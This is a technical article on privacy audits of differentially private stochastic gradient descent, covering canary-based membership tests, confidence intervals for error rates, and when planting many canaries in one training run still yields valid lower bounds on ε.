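# Auditing DP-SGD with many canaries in one training run, and when the error-rate estimates are valid

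## How a privacy audit of DP-SGD works

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation depends very little on any one record in the data. It matters in machine learning because a neural network can memorise parts of its training data, and an outsider with access to the trained model can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training set. The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A privacy audit tests the guarantee experimentally. The auditor adds an example, called a canary, to the training data and then tries to detect its presence from the trained model. The success rate of this test gives a lower bound on how much the algorithm leaks. Estimating that rate reliably takes many trials, and in a standard audit each trial requires a complete training run. Auditors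 have therefore begun to plant many canaries in one run, which takes less computation but is harder to justify statistically.

### The guarantee and the algorithm

Take a randomised training algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one example. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

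One example can thus multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ well below one over the number of training examples (10⁻⁵ is a common choice), so most of the discussion is about ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, and it is unclear how much protection remains. Some papers define ε by replacing one example with another instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so ε values from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

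Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (how the model's error on that example changes with each of its weights), and moves the weights so as to reduce the error. DP-SGD alters this procedure. One step, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, set it out, goes as follows:

1. Each training example enters the batch independently with probability q.
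2. The algorithm computes the gradient g of every example in the batch and clips it to a maximum length c, replacing g by min(1, c/‖g‖) · g.
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It multiplies the noisy sum by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

Clipping ensures that including one example shifts the gradient sum by at most c, so noise on the scale of σc obscures the shift. Without clipping, an example with a very large gradient could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Random sampling also helps, because an example cannot influence a step if it is not in the batch.

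A program called a privacy accountant then takes q, σ and the number of steps and computes ε for the whole training run. The result depends heavily on how the accountant adds up the privacy loss from each step. Plain summation gives values of ε above 10,000 for accurate networks, while the refined accounting developed since 2016 proves values below 10 for the same algorithm (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Adversary Instantiation*).

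### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from audits

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes S. For a fixed δ, the true ε is therefore the supremum of log((P[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / P[M(D′) ∈ S]) over all such pairs and sets, where log is the natural logarithm (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*). Nobody can find that supremum by trying cases. A proof covers all cases by reasoning about the worst one, which gives an upper bound that may be higher than the true ε. An auditor picks one pair of datasets and one set of outcomes and estimates the log-ratio for that case. Because no single case can exceed the supremum, this estimate, once corrected for sampling error, is a lower bound on ε.

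If the lower bound is above the proved upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake, unless the result is a statistical fluke. Mistakes in code are found more often. A privacy accountant's figure applies only to software that does what the mathematics assumes, and Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, list wrongly scaled noise and faulty sampling among the ways real implementations depart from it. They add that a regulator could use an audit to check that a company has not deployed a weaker guarantee than it promised. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. They compared the code's internal state on neighbouring datasets, because testing outputs alone requires a large number of samples and does not identify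 the faulty component. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports audits of single training steps in four published methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library. In the settings audited, all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows.

Audits also measure how loose the proved privacy bounds are. The noise that makes training private reduces accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite 2022 figures in which private training on the image dataset CIFAR-10 reached about 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to pass 80%. If the true ε were far below the proved one, developers could claim more privacy without losing accuracy. A wide gap between an audit's lower bound and the proved upper bound can mean either that the proof is pessimistic or that the attack is weak. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker every power that the proof assumes, including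 the choice of the whole dataset. The lower bound then matched the upper one, which showed that the proof is tight in the worst case.

An audit cannot certify that an implementation is private, because the guarantee covers every possible example and a failed attack on one canary leaves all the others untested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a survey of the field by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), is therefore too generous when it suggests that an auditor's failure to refute a guarantee can assure users, at some level of confidence, that it holds.

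### From a membership test to a value of ε

The auditor fixes a dataset D and a canary x, and wants to distinguish models trained on D from models trained on D with x added. The test computes a score for the canary from the trained model and returns "present" if the score exceeds a threshold. A common score is the negative of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the canary's label. A mislabelled image makes a good canary because a model trained without it is unlikely to predict the wrong label.

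The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the test judges the canary present when it was used in training, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same verdict when it was not. Both are probabilities of a single event under two neighbouring datasets. Let S be the set of trained models that draw the verdict "present". Then TPR = P[M(D ∪ {x}) ∈ S] and FPR = P[M(D) ∈ S], and the definition of differential privacy says at once that

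TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and hence ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The same argument for the verdict "absent" gives ε ≥ log((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and auditors report the larger of the two bounds. Both bounds are valid however the score works, though a poor score makes them low. A test that rarely raises a false alarm can give a higher bound than one that is right most of the time. With δ negligible, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% give ε ≥ 2.2, whereas a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1% give ε ≥ 3.0. The choice of threshold therefore matters a good deal, and the auditor has to make it on separate models, before seeing the scores used to compute the bound.

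### What the auditor can see

In a white-box audit, the auditor sees every training step, while in a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the final model or its answers to queries. Papers use these terms inconsistently, as Modi and colleagues complain, partly because the terms conflate what the auditor sees with what the auditor may insert. Some auditors insert an ordinary training example, and others insert a gradient directly. No real contributor of data could insert a gradient, but the privacy proofs allow for it.

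*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these settings. Its strongest audit uses a Dirac canary, whose gradient is zero except at one coordinate, where it equals the clipping length. The auditor's score at each step is the dot product of this gradient with the noisy sum. After rescaling, the score is a Gaussian draw with mean 1 if the canary was included and mean 0 if it was not, which is exactly the case analysed in the privacy proof. For a CIFAR-10 network with a proved ε of 8, this audit gave a lower bound of about 7.1. A black-box audit of the same type of network, with a blank or mislabelled image as the canary, gave about 1.6 at best, though random batch sampling may account for part of the difference.

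Black-box audits have since improved. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) start training from deliberately unfavourable weights, which the proofs permit. With training sets of 1,000 records, they obtain lower bounds of 7.21 on MNIST's handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, against a proved ε of 10. On the full datasets, the bounds fall to 6.48 and 4.96. Researchers disagree about whether such audits are tight. Modi and colleagues describe audits as nearly tight, within about 30% of the proved ε, under a broad range of conditions. In their survey, Annamalai and colleagues conclude that audits with access only to the final model are still far from tight. Some of the more optimistic assessments also rely on statistical shortcuts that, as Modi and colleagues acknowledge, can inflate the lower bound.

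### Confidence intervals for the error rates

The inequality for ε uses true probabilities, which the auditor can only estimate from counts. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical test that returns only one true positive and no false positives. The measured FPR is zero, so the formula gives ε = ∞. To guard against this, the auditor replaces the measured FPR with an upper confidence limit and the measured TPR with a lower one.

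Most audits take these limits from the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose the test outputs "present" in x out of m independent trials. The upper limit at error probability η is the largest rate at which a count of x or fewer would have probability at least η. The lower limit is the smallest rate at which a count of x or more would have probability at least η. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution because a normal approximation can be inaccurate when rates are close to zero. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) shows how to combine the two limits. For 95% confidence overall, each limit gets an error probability of 2.5%, so the chance that either fails is at most 5%. When both hold, the resulting ε is a true lower bound.

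The 95% confidence level means that if auditors repeated the whole audit many times on fresh runs, at least 95% of the lower bounds would be no larger than the true ε. It does not mean that the true ε has a 95% probability of lying above the bound from one particular audit. Coverage is the proportion of bounds that are correct, and a procedure is valid if its coverage is at least the confidence it claims. For Clopper-Pearson, this depends on the trials being independent and having the same probability of success. Separate training runs with fresh random seeds meet that condition by construction, but it is not obvious that several canaries in one model do.

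### What a multi-run audit costs

A multi-run audit puts these pieces together. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack is perfect: 1,000 true positives, no false positives. The upper limit on the FPR solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0037. By symmetry the lower limit on the TPR is about 0.9963. Taking δ as 0, the audit yields

ε ≥ log(0.9963 / 0.0037) ≈ 5.6.

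This is the best possible result, so the audit can certify at most 5.6, even for an algorithm that adds no noise. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues give the same ceiling for their 1,000 trials, and Jagielski and colleagues calculate 4.54 for 500 trials at 99% confidence. The ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of runs, reaching about 7.9 with 10,000 models per side and about 10.2 with 100,000.

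The correction lowers the estimate of ε more for real attacks, which are far from perfect. One black-box attack in *Adversary Instantiation*, on CIFAR-10 models with a proved ε of 4, had a TPR of 0.017 and an FPR of 0.002. If these rates were exact, they would imply ε ≈ 2.1, but the certified bound after 1,000 trials was 0.31.

With enough training runs, this method can refute a false privacy claim. Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code of a private training scheme that claimed ε = 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus a canary, which was one mislabelled digit. They had chosen the test's threshold on models that they then discarded. The test classified the canary as present in the training data of 174 models trained without it and 4,922 trained with it. They concluded that ε > 2.79, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰. The code had divided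 by the batch size once too often, which made the noise too small by that factor. Because the error was so large, a thousand models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence. *Tight Auditing* deliberately introduced a subtler bug, which raised the true ε from 1.27 to as much as 2.17, and an audit based on the inequality above did not detect it.

The required computation grows quickly. The 1,000-trial experiments with that black-box attack took 3,000 hours of GPU time, on small models. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes an audit that computed its error rates from 980,000 models. In a simple Gaussian setting, Nasr and colleagues found in *Tight Auditing* that the standard calculation came close to the true ε only after 100 million observations. They reduced the number of training runs to two by treating every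 step as a separate observation, but this requires white-box access. Because their method tests steps one at a time, it would probably also miss a fault in how the code samples its batches. An auditor who plants one canary and sees only the final model gets one observation per training run.

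## Testing many canaries at once, and the independence assumption

An auditor can plant 1,000 mislabelled images in one training set and test the finished model for each of them, which gives 1,000 verdicts. Two groups of researchers used this approach in 2021 and 2022. To calculate ε, both made the independence assumption, treating verdicts from the same model as if they came from separate models.

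### The first audits that reused a model

*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek Esmaeili, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the shortcut to audit label differential privacy, a weaker guarantee than that of DP-SGD. Label differential privacy protects only the labels of the training examples, so neighbouring datasets contain the same images and differ in one label. The paper proposed two training methods. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to each label before training. The other method builds on PATE, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels and noise hides the exact count.

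To measure the leakage, they changed 1,000 labels at random, trained one model and tried to infer the changed labels from it. They used the rate of correct guesses instead of true-positive and false-positive rates. When an auditor chooses between two equally likely labels, label privacy caps the probability of a correct guess at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a high success rate implies a high ε. They put a binomial confidence interval around the success rate and explicitly assumed that the guesses were independent.

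They also compared one model holding 1,000 canaries with ten models holding 100 each. Both designs put many canaries in each model, so the comparison lacks the most important baseline, one canary per model. Still, independence is more plausible for ALIBI than for DP-SGD, because ALIBI draws separate noise for each label, and two canaries affect each other only through the training that follows. DP-SGD adds one draw of noise to the sum of the gradients in a batch, so canaries with overlapping gradients are exposed to the same noise.

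Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, extended the shortcut to the full guarantee and to DP-SGD. Their auditor prepares m pairs of examples and flips a coin for each pair to decide which member enters the training set. After training one model, the auditor guesses which member of each pair was used. Counting one member of each pair as the canary turns these guesses into a TPR and an FPR. They aimed for 1,000 guesses per experiment and compared m = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which took 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 models respectively. Across six settings, this required 6,666 models and about 10,000 hours of GPU time. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to classify the sentiment of short texts, each with and without DP-SGD. For the images, they tried both random examples and ones they had selected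 as especially vulnerable.

They acknowledged that guesses from a shared model are not independent and that the resulting estimates "need not be faithful". They expected the shortcut to work anyway, because the attacker judges one pair at a time and should gain little from unrelated differences elsewhere in the training data. This is a reasonable argument about how much an attacker can learn about one canary, but it doesn't establish how correlated the 1,000 guesses are.

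Their statistical method also relies on independence, because it uses a binomial model of the error counts. If the attack makes k errors of one kind in n trials, they describe the unknown error rate by a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. They combine the distributions for the two kinds of error. The probability that ε is below some value is then the probability that the two error rates are compatible with that value. The resulting intervals are up to 40% narrower than Clopper-Pearson ones. In a simulated attack with 60% accuracy, about 500 trials sufficed to estimate ε to within 0.15, where Clopper-Pearson needed about 1,500. Clopper-Pearson intervals usually contain the true error rate more often than their nominal confidence level, and this margin can compensate for a little correlation between trials. The Bayesian intervals are narrower because they remove this margin,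 which leaves less room for correlation.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues concluded that the shortcut generally gives faithful estimates for models trained with differential privacy, and that it cuts computation by two to three orders of magnitude. Their counts support much less than that. The estimates agreed with the baseline because there was almost no signal for the attacks to detect. For the vulnerable CIFAR-10 examples at ε = 10, the attack returned the same answer in 999 of 1,000 trials with one pair per model, and in all 1,000 trials with 10 or 100 pairs per model. For randomly drawn examples with one pair per model, the TPR was 36% and the FPR 37%, which is no better than chance. The attack on the private text model returned "present" twice in 1,000 trials. In all three private settings, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on ε was zero at every value of m.

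### The objections of 2023

Steinke and colleagues objected that the shortcut had no theoretical justification, because the samples behind its TPR and FPR estimates are not independent. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) made the same objection in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* and added that the earlier audits had ignored group privacy, the weaker guarantee that applies when two datasets differ in several examples. To replace the shortcut, Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that holds under any dependence, and Pillutla and colleagues built confidence intervals from the measured correlation.

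An audit with many canaries can go wrong because of group privacy, correlation between verdicts or interference between canaries. These effects are easy to confuse because they all grow with the number of canaries. Ignoring group privacy or correlation can raise the reported ε above the true value, whereas interference lowers the reported ε.

### Comparing all the canaries with none

Suppose the auditor trains one model on D and another on D with K canaries added. Testing every canary on both models gives K verdicts for the TPR and K for the FPR. The two datasets now differ in K examples, however, so the guarantee for neighbouring datasets does not apply directly. To reach the second dataset from the first, the auditor has to pass through K neighbouring pairs, and the factor e^ε and the allowance δ apply at each one. As Pillutla and colleagues set out, the whole chain therefore guarantees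 only

TPR ≤ e^(Kε) · FPR + δ · (e^(Kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0, a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1% imply ε ≥ log 20 ≈ 3.0 for one canary. When training with 1,000 canaries is compared with training with none, the same rates imply only 1,000ε ≥ 3.0, or ε ≥ 0.003. A nonzero δ weakens the bound even more through the additive term. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this term exceeds 1 for 13 or more canaries, so the inequality no longer rules out any TPR and FPR.

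An auditor who ignores the factor K can overstate the privacy leak. Suppose an algorithm adds up one number per example and publishes the sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. Each of ten canaries contributes 1 to the sum, and the other examples contribute 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the true ε of this algorithm is about 0.34. The auditor judges all ten canaries to be present when the published sum exceeds 10. This happens 16% of the time with no canaries and 50% of the time with all ten, so the ordinary formula gives ε ≥ 1.15, more than three times the true value. The calculation uses exact probabilities, so more training runs would not correct the error.

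Independent coin flips avoid this problem. Suppose a separate coin decides whether each canary enters the training set, and fix every coin except one. The two remaining possibilities are neighbouring datasets, so the TPR and FPR of that canary satisfy the ordinary inequality with ε. Averaging over the other coins preserves the inequality, and so does averaging over the canaries. The average rates therefore obey

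average TPR ≤ e^ε · average FPR + δ,

with no factor of K. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues flipped a coin for every pair, so the same reasoning covers their average rates, with ε defined by replacing an example. The group-privacy criticism by Pillutla and colleagues is too broad in this respect.

The inequality for averages is not enough to justify the confidence interval. To bound how far the counts from one run may stray from the true probabilities, the auditor also needs to know how all the verdicts behave jointly. Applying differential privacy directly to the joint distribution reintroduces the factor K. Steinke and colleagues avoid this factor by using the independence of the coin flips, which the auditor controls, instead of assuming that the verdicts are independent.

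### What correlation does to the interval

Let X₁, …, X_m be the verdicts on m canaries, with X_i = 1 for "present". Suppose each verdict has probability p of being 1 and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), and the covariance of a pair is ρp(1 − p). The sum of the verdicts contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the measured rate:

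Var = p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

For ρ = 0, this is the usual binomial variance. For positive ρ, the measured rate varies as much as if the auditor had only

m_eff = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent canaries. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the bracket is 10.99 and the effective number is about 91. A correlation this small would be hard to notice between any two canaries, yet it removes nine tenths of the information in the sample. The interval should be about 3.3 times as wide as the binomial formula makes it. By a normal approximation, an upper limit on the FPR that claims 97.5% confidence would hold only about 72% of the time.

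Ignoring correlation between canaries can greatly inflate the lower bound on ε. Suppose an auditor detects 200 of 1,000 canaries that were in the training data and raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 canaries that were not. Treating all the verdicts as independent gives ε ≥ 2.3 at 95% confidence by the Clopper-Pearson method. If correlation leaves each group equivalent to only 91 independent canaries, with roughly the same proportions, the bound is about 0.7. Correlation does not bias the measured rates, but assuming independence makes their confidence intervals too narrow. The first bound will therefore exceed the true ε more than 5% of the time if the leak is close to the one measured.

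Planting more canaries in one model has limited benefit because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as m grows. At ρ = 0.01, even a million canaries are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. Additional runs help much more. Ten models with 100 canaries each, the alternative design that Malek Esmaeili and colleagues tried, would be equivalent to about 500 independent canaries at the same ρ. Multiple runs also show how much the measured rate varies from run to run, which a single run cannot. Pillutla and colleagues note that with n runs of K independent tests each, the width of the interval would shrink in proportion to 1/√(nK). With real tests, the interval shrinks less, by an amount that depends on their correlation.

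In the extreme case, something specific to the run shifts every score. For example, one training run might end with weights that give all mislabelled images a slightly lower loss. Suppose each canary's score is the sum of two Gaussian terms with mean zero. One has standard deviation 1 and is drawn separately for each canary, while the other has standard deviation 0.5 and takes a single value for the whole run. The auditor guesses "present" when the score exceeds 2. The average FPR over many runs is 3.7%, but in a run where the shared term is −0.5, it is 0.62%. An auditor who tests 10,000 unused canaries on that model will find about 62 false positives and obtain a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.48% to 0.79%. The interval is accurate for that run, but it excludes the 3.7% rate over all runs, which is the one the auditor needs.

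Suppose the canaries have no effect on the model. The auditor measures the FPR on the run just described and the TPR on another run, where the shared term is +0.5, and gets a TPR of about 6.7%. With 10,000 canaries in each run, the calculation gives ε ≥ 2.1 for an algorithm that leaks nothing about the canaries. A shared term of this size is only one standard deviation from the mean. In this example, about four in ten pairs of runs would produce a positive lower bound, though the auditor claims to be wrong at most one time in twenty.

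Measuring both rates on the same model removes much of this error. The shift then raises or lowers the TPR and FPR together, and if the canaries have no effect, the two rates remain equal apart from sampling error. The threshold can also adapt to the run. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues set theirs at a fixed percentile of each model's losses and found that this made a stronger attack than using the same threshold for every model. A percentile threshold moves with a shift common to all losses, but it does not remove correlation confined to some of the canaries, such as those that share a label.

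### Interference lowers the rates themselves

Correlation between canaries makes a measured error rate less reliable without changing its expected value, whereas interference changes the expected value by making canaries harder to detect when others are in the same run. DP-SGD adds the canaries' gradients into the same noisy sums. An auditor looking for one canary does not know which others are present, so their contributions to its score act as additional noise.

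Interference between canaries makes the audit weaker but not invalid. Differential privacy has to hold whatever else is in the training data, including 999 other canaries. If interference reduces the average TPR from 20% to 10% while the FPR stays at 1%, the implied lower bound on ε falls from 3.0 to 2.3, and both figures are true lower bounds. The lower one underestimates what an attacker could learn about a canary planted alone. A larger sample will not recover the difference, because the average rates have changed.

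The models that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained without differential privacy had a clear signal that could be lost. The table gives the rates calculated from their CIFAR-10 counts and the lower ends of their 90% Clopper-Pearson intervals for ε.

| Pairs per model | Models | Random examples: TPR / FPR | Lower bound on ε | Vulnerable examples: TPR / FPR | Lower bound on ε |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
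| 1 | 1,000 | 12.9% / 0.4% | 2.0 | 36.8% / 0.6% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 17.1% / 1.0% | 1.8 | 20.9% / 18.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.1% / 0.6% | 1.2 | 16.7% / 12.6% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5% / 0.4% | 0.74 | 17.7% / 15.1% | 0 |

For random examples, the TPR with 1,000 pairs in one model is about a third of the TPR with one pair per model. Interference is a plausible cause, but the 1,000-pair result comes from a single model, so the auditor cannot separate the effect of interference from the peculiarities of that run. The TPR also does not decline steadily as pairs are added, since it is highest with ten pairs per model.

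The results for vulnerable examples are harder to explain. The lower bound drops from 2.9 to zero with only ten pairs per model, mainly because the FPR rises thirtyfold. Interference alone seems unlikely to cause this, since nine additional pairs are a small change to a training set of tens of thousands of images. The threshold may have suited one design better than the others. The examples may also have differed, because an auditor who needs more pairs has to include less vulnerable ones. We cannot tell from the counts which explanation is right.

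For the text model without privacy, the evidence of interference is weak. With 1,000 pairs per model instead of one, true positives fell from 31 to 25 and false positives rose from 5 to 7. Changes this small could easily be chance, yet they reduced the Clopper-Pearson lower bound from 0.60 to 0.14. When false positives are this rare, two more can change the bound considerably.

In the preprint, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues concluded that reusing models leads to significant underestimation when training is not private. They left these comparisons out of the conference version (2023) and listed the shortcut as future work. They reported "mixed results" from adapting it to the full guarantee, and had not found conditions under which it behaved consistently across datasets and attacks.

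## A proof for one run: counting correct guesses under any dependence

An auditor with a single model cannot tell how much its error rates differ from their averages over many runs. Steinke and colleagues count the auditor's correct guesses instead of estimating those averages. They prove that differential privacy limits this count in any one run, no matter how the canaries' scores depend on one another.

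### The coin-flip procedure

The auditor starts with m canaries and a set of ordinary training examples, and then:

1. tosses a fair coin for each canary, putting it in the training set on heads and leaving it out on tails (all the ordinary examples go in);
2. trains one model on the resulting dataset;
3. computes a score for every canary, including those left out, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence that the canary was in;
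4. ranks the scores, guesses "in" for the k₊ highest and "out" for the k₋ lowest, and abstains on the rest;
5. compares the r = k₊ + k₋ guesses with the coins and counts the correct ones. Call this count W.

In a black-box audit, Steinke and colleagues score a canary by how much its loss fell between the untrained and the trained model. In a white-box audit, they take the dot product of the canary's clipped gradient with the change in the weights at each step and sum the results. The proof holds for any score, but a score unrelated to membership produces about r/2 correct guesses and a lower bound near zero.

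Abstaining helps because canaries in the middle of the ranking provide little evidence, and guessing on them would lower the proportion of correct guesses. But fewer guesses mean more sampling error, so the auditor has to balance the proportion correct against the number of guesses.

With one coin per canary, the size of the training set is random. An auditor who needs a fixed size can arrange 2m canaries in m pairs and flip one coin per pair to choose which canary to include, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had done. The audit then tests the replacement version of differential privacy. An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for adding or removing one example is only guaranteed to be (2ε, (e^ε + 1)δ)-differentially private for replacing one.

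### The proof for δ = 0

Let S_i be 1 if the training set includes canary i and −1 if it doesn't, and let T be the complete list of guesses. Suppose the training algorithm is (ε, 0)-differentially private. The guesses depend on the S_i only through the trained model, and no calculation on a private output can make it less private, so T is also (ε, 0)-differentially private.

Now fix one possible list of guesses, t, and go through the canaries in order. Given t and the results of the earlier coins, how probable is it that coin i came up heads? Before training, the probability was ½ whatever the earlier coins had shown. Bayes' rule therefore gives

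P[S_i = 1 | T = t, earlier coins] = A / (A + B),

where A is the probability of the guesses t when canary i is in, and B is their probability when it is out, both given the earlier coins. For any fixed setting of the later coins, the two datasets differ only in canary i, so the two probabilities are within a factor e^ε of each other. Averaging over the later coins preserves this, because their distribution does not depend on coin i. The ratio A/B thus lies between e^−ε and e^ε, and

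1/(e^ε + 1) ≤ P[S_i = 1 | T = t, earlier coins] ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

The probability of tails has the same limits. So whichever way the auditor guessed, guess i is correct with probability at most p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), even given which earlier guesses were correct.

The rest is induction on the number of guesses. Suppose that the number of correct guesses among the first j − 1 is no more likely to reach any given value than a binomial count with j − 1 trials and success probability p. The next guess adds one with probability at most p, whatever came before. An independent coin with probability p adds one at least as often, so the comparison still holds after j guesses. To see this concretely, draw a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each guess, and call the guess correct if the number is below its conditional probability. This procedure reproduces the distribution of the real results.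 Every number that makes a guess correct is also below p, and the count of numbers below p is exactly binomial. Therefore, for every v,

P[W ≥ v] ≤ P[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v].

The bound is tight at δ = 0. Randomised response, which reports each coin correctly with probability p, independently of the others, satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy and meets the bound with equality.

Correlation between scores is harmless once t is fixed. The guesses are then fixed too, even if a disturbance raised or lowered all the scores together, and only the coins remain uncertain. The auditor tossed the coins independently. Knowing the output may make them dependent on one another, but the limit p applies to each coin given any result for the earlier ones. If the canaries have no effect on the model, ε is 0 and every guess is right with probability exactly ½, so the shared shift in scores that misled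 the auditor in the previous section produces a positive lower bound in at most 5% of runs.

The results of the guesses may be strongly correlated. Suppose an algorithm publishes only noise in half of its runs, and in the other half reports each coin correctly with probability 88%, the limit for ε = 2. The correlation between two guesses is about 0.17, so by the variance formula 1,000 canaries would be equivalent to about six independent ones. The bound is still valid, because the audit returns nearly 2 in the informative runs and about 0 in the others, and neither figure overstates the true ε of 2. Variation in accuracy from run to run does not invalidate the bound because the theorem limits how much even the most revealing run can leak, and the auditor never has to estimate an average over runs.

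### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose a developer claims (4, 0)-differential privacy, which limits accuracy to 98.2%. At that limit, an auditor who makes 100 guesses would get all of them right with probability 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.163. An algorithm that satisfies the claim could therefore produce a perfect score about one time in six, so the auditor can't reject the claim at 95% confidence. Rejecting it with a perfect score takes at least 166 guesses, for which the probability is 0.049. With 165, the probability is just above 0.05.

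The lower bound on ε is the largest value that the count rules out. To compute it, the auditor takes the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the accuracy and converts it to log-odds. For 100 correct guesses out of 100, this gives ε ≥ 3.49. The calculation is the same as if each guess came from its own training run. The proof therefore justifies the binomial interval that Malek Esmaeili and colleagues had assumed for their success rate, provided that fair coins chose between the two labels and δ was 0.

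A perfect attack on 2,000 models in a multi-run audit gives a lower bound of about 5.6 on ε, whereas 2,000 perfect guesses on a single model give 6.5. The one-run bound is higher because the auditor needs one confidence limit instead of two. Steinke and colleagues calculate a lower bound of 3.87 for 10,000 guesses at 98.2% accuracy, the highest that ε = 4 allows.

Small audits can also mislead in the other direction, by failing to refute a false claim. An auditor can check an attack by running the code with the noise switched off, which should make almost every guess correct. But with 100 canaries, even a perfect score certifies a lower bound of only ε = 3.49, so the check cannot refute a claim of ε = 4 for code that adds no noise. A perfect score would refute a claim of ε = 3, because its probability would be about 0.008 if that claim were true.

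The theorem applies to any private algorithm, not only to DP-SGD. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes applying it to a method for private set union, which publishes items that users hold without revealing whether any one user took part. Algorithmist, a research agent built on GitHub Copilot, found a three-item counterexample to the method's published privacy proof. A one-run audit then gave evidence that the implementation does not satisfy the privacy guarantee. The audit adds to the counterexample because a mistaken proof does not by itself show how much the code leaks.

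### How guess counts relate to the error rates

Fair coins make the proportion of correct guesses equivalent to the TPR and FPR used in earlier audits. A canary is in with probability ½, so a correct "in" guess has probability ½ · TPR and a wrong one has probability ½ · FPR. The odds that an "in" guess is right are therefore

P[correct] / P[wrong] = TPR / FPR.

The logarithm of these odds is the lower bound on ε that the earlier formula gives when δ is 0. By the same reasoning, the odds that an "out" guess is right are (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR), with both rates taken at the threshold for guessing "out".

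Counting correct guesses can avoid a correction that estimating the two rates would require. In the previous section's example of 200 detections and 10 false alarms, with 1,000 canaries in each group, a correlation of 0.01 reduced the lower bound from 2.3 to about 0.7. Suppose instead that fair coins had assigned all 2,000 canaries in one run, and that the auditor had decided beforehand to guess "in" for the 210 highest scores. With 200 correct guesses out of 210, the theorem gives ε ≥ 2.45 at δ = 0, whatever the correlation. The bound of 0.7 allows for separate errors in the estimates of the two average rates. Those errors are real, but the guess count needs no allowance for them, because privacy limits the odds of a correct guess on this particular model, and the coins alone determine how far the count can exceed what those odds predict.

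Biased coins change how ε limits the accuracy of guesses. When 90% of canaries are included, an auditor who ignores the model and always guesses "in" is right 90% of the time. For an inclusion probability of q, Steinke and colleagues prove that an "in" guess is correct with probability at most q · e^ε/(q · e^ε + 1 − q), but they expect biased coins to make audits weaker.

### What a nonzero δ costs

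DP-SGD has a positive δ, and the proof above then needs a correction. Some outputs may reveal a coin completely, as long as they are rare enough. Steinke and colleagues allow for this by splitting the correct guesses into two groups. The first obeys the binomial limit. The other consists of guesses made correct by a failure of that limit, and its average size is at most 2mδ. Write f(v) for the binomial probability of v or more correct guesses. Their theorem is

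P[W ≥ v] ≤ f(v) + 2mδ · max [f(v − i) − f(v)] / i,

where the maximum is over whole numbers i from 1 to m.

The maximum accounts for the worst case, in which the extra correct guesses arrive together. An average of 2mδ extra correct guesses can come from a few in many runs, or from i at once with probability 2mδ/i. Then the auditor needs only v − i correct guesses from the rest. The maximum is over i, so the bound uses the value that raises the error probability most. For the 200 correct guesses out of 210, with 2,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, this adds only about 0.003 to the error probability.

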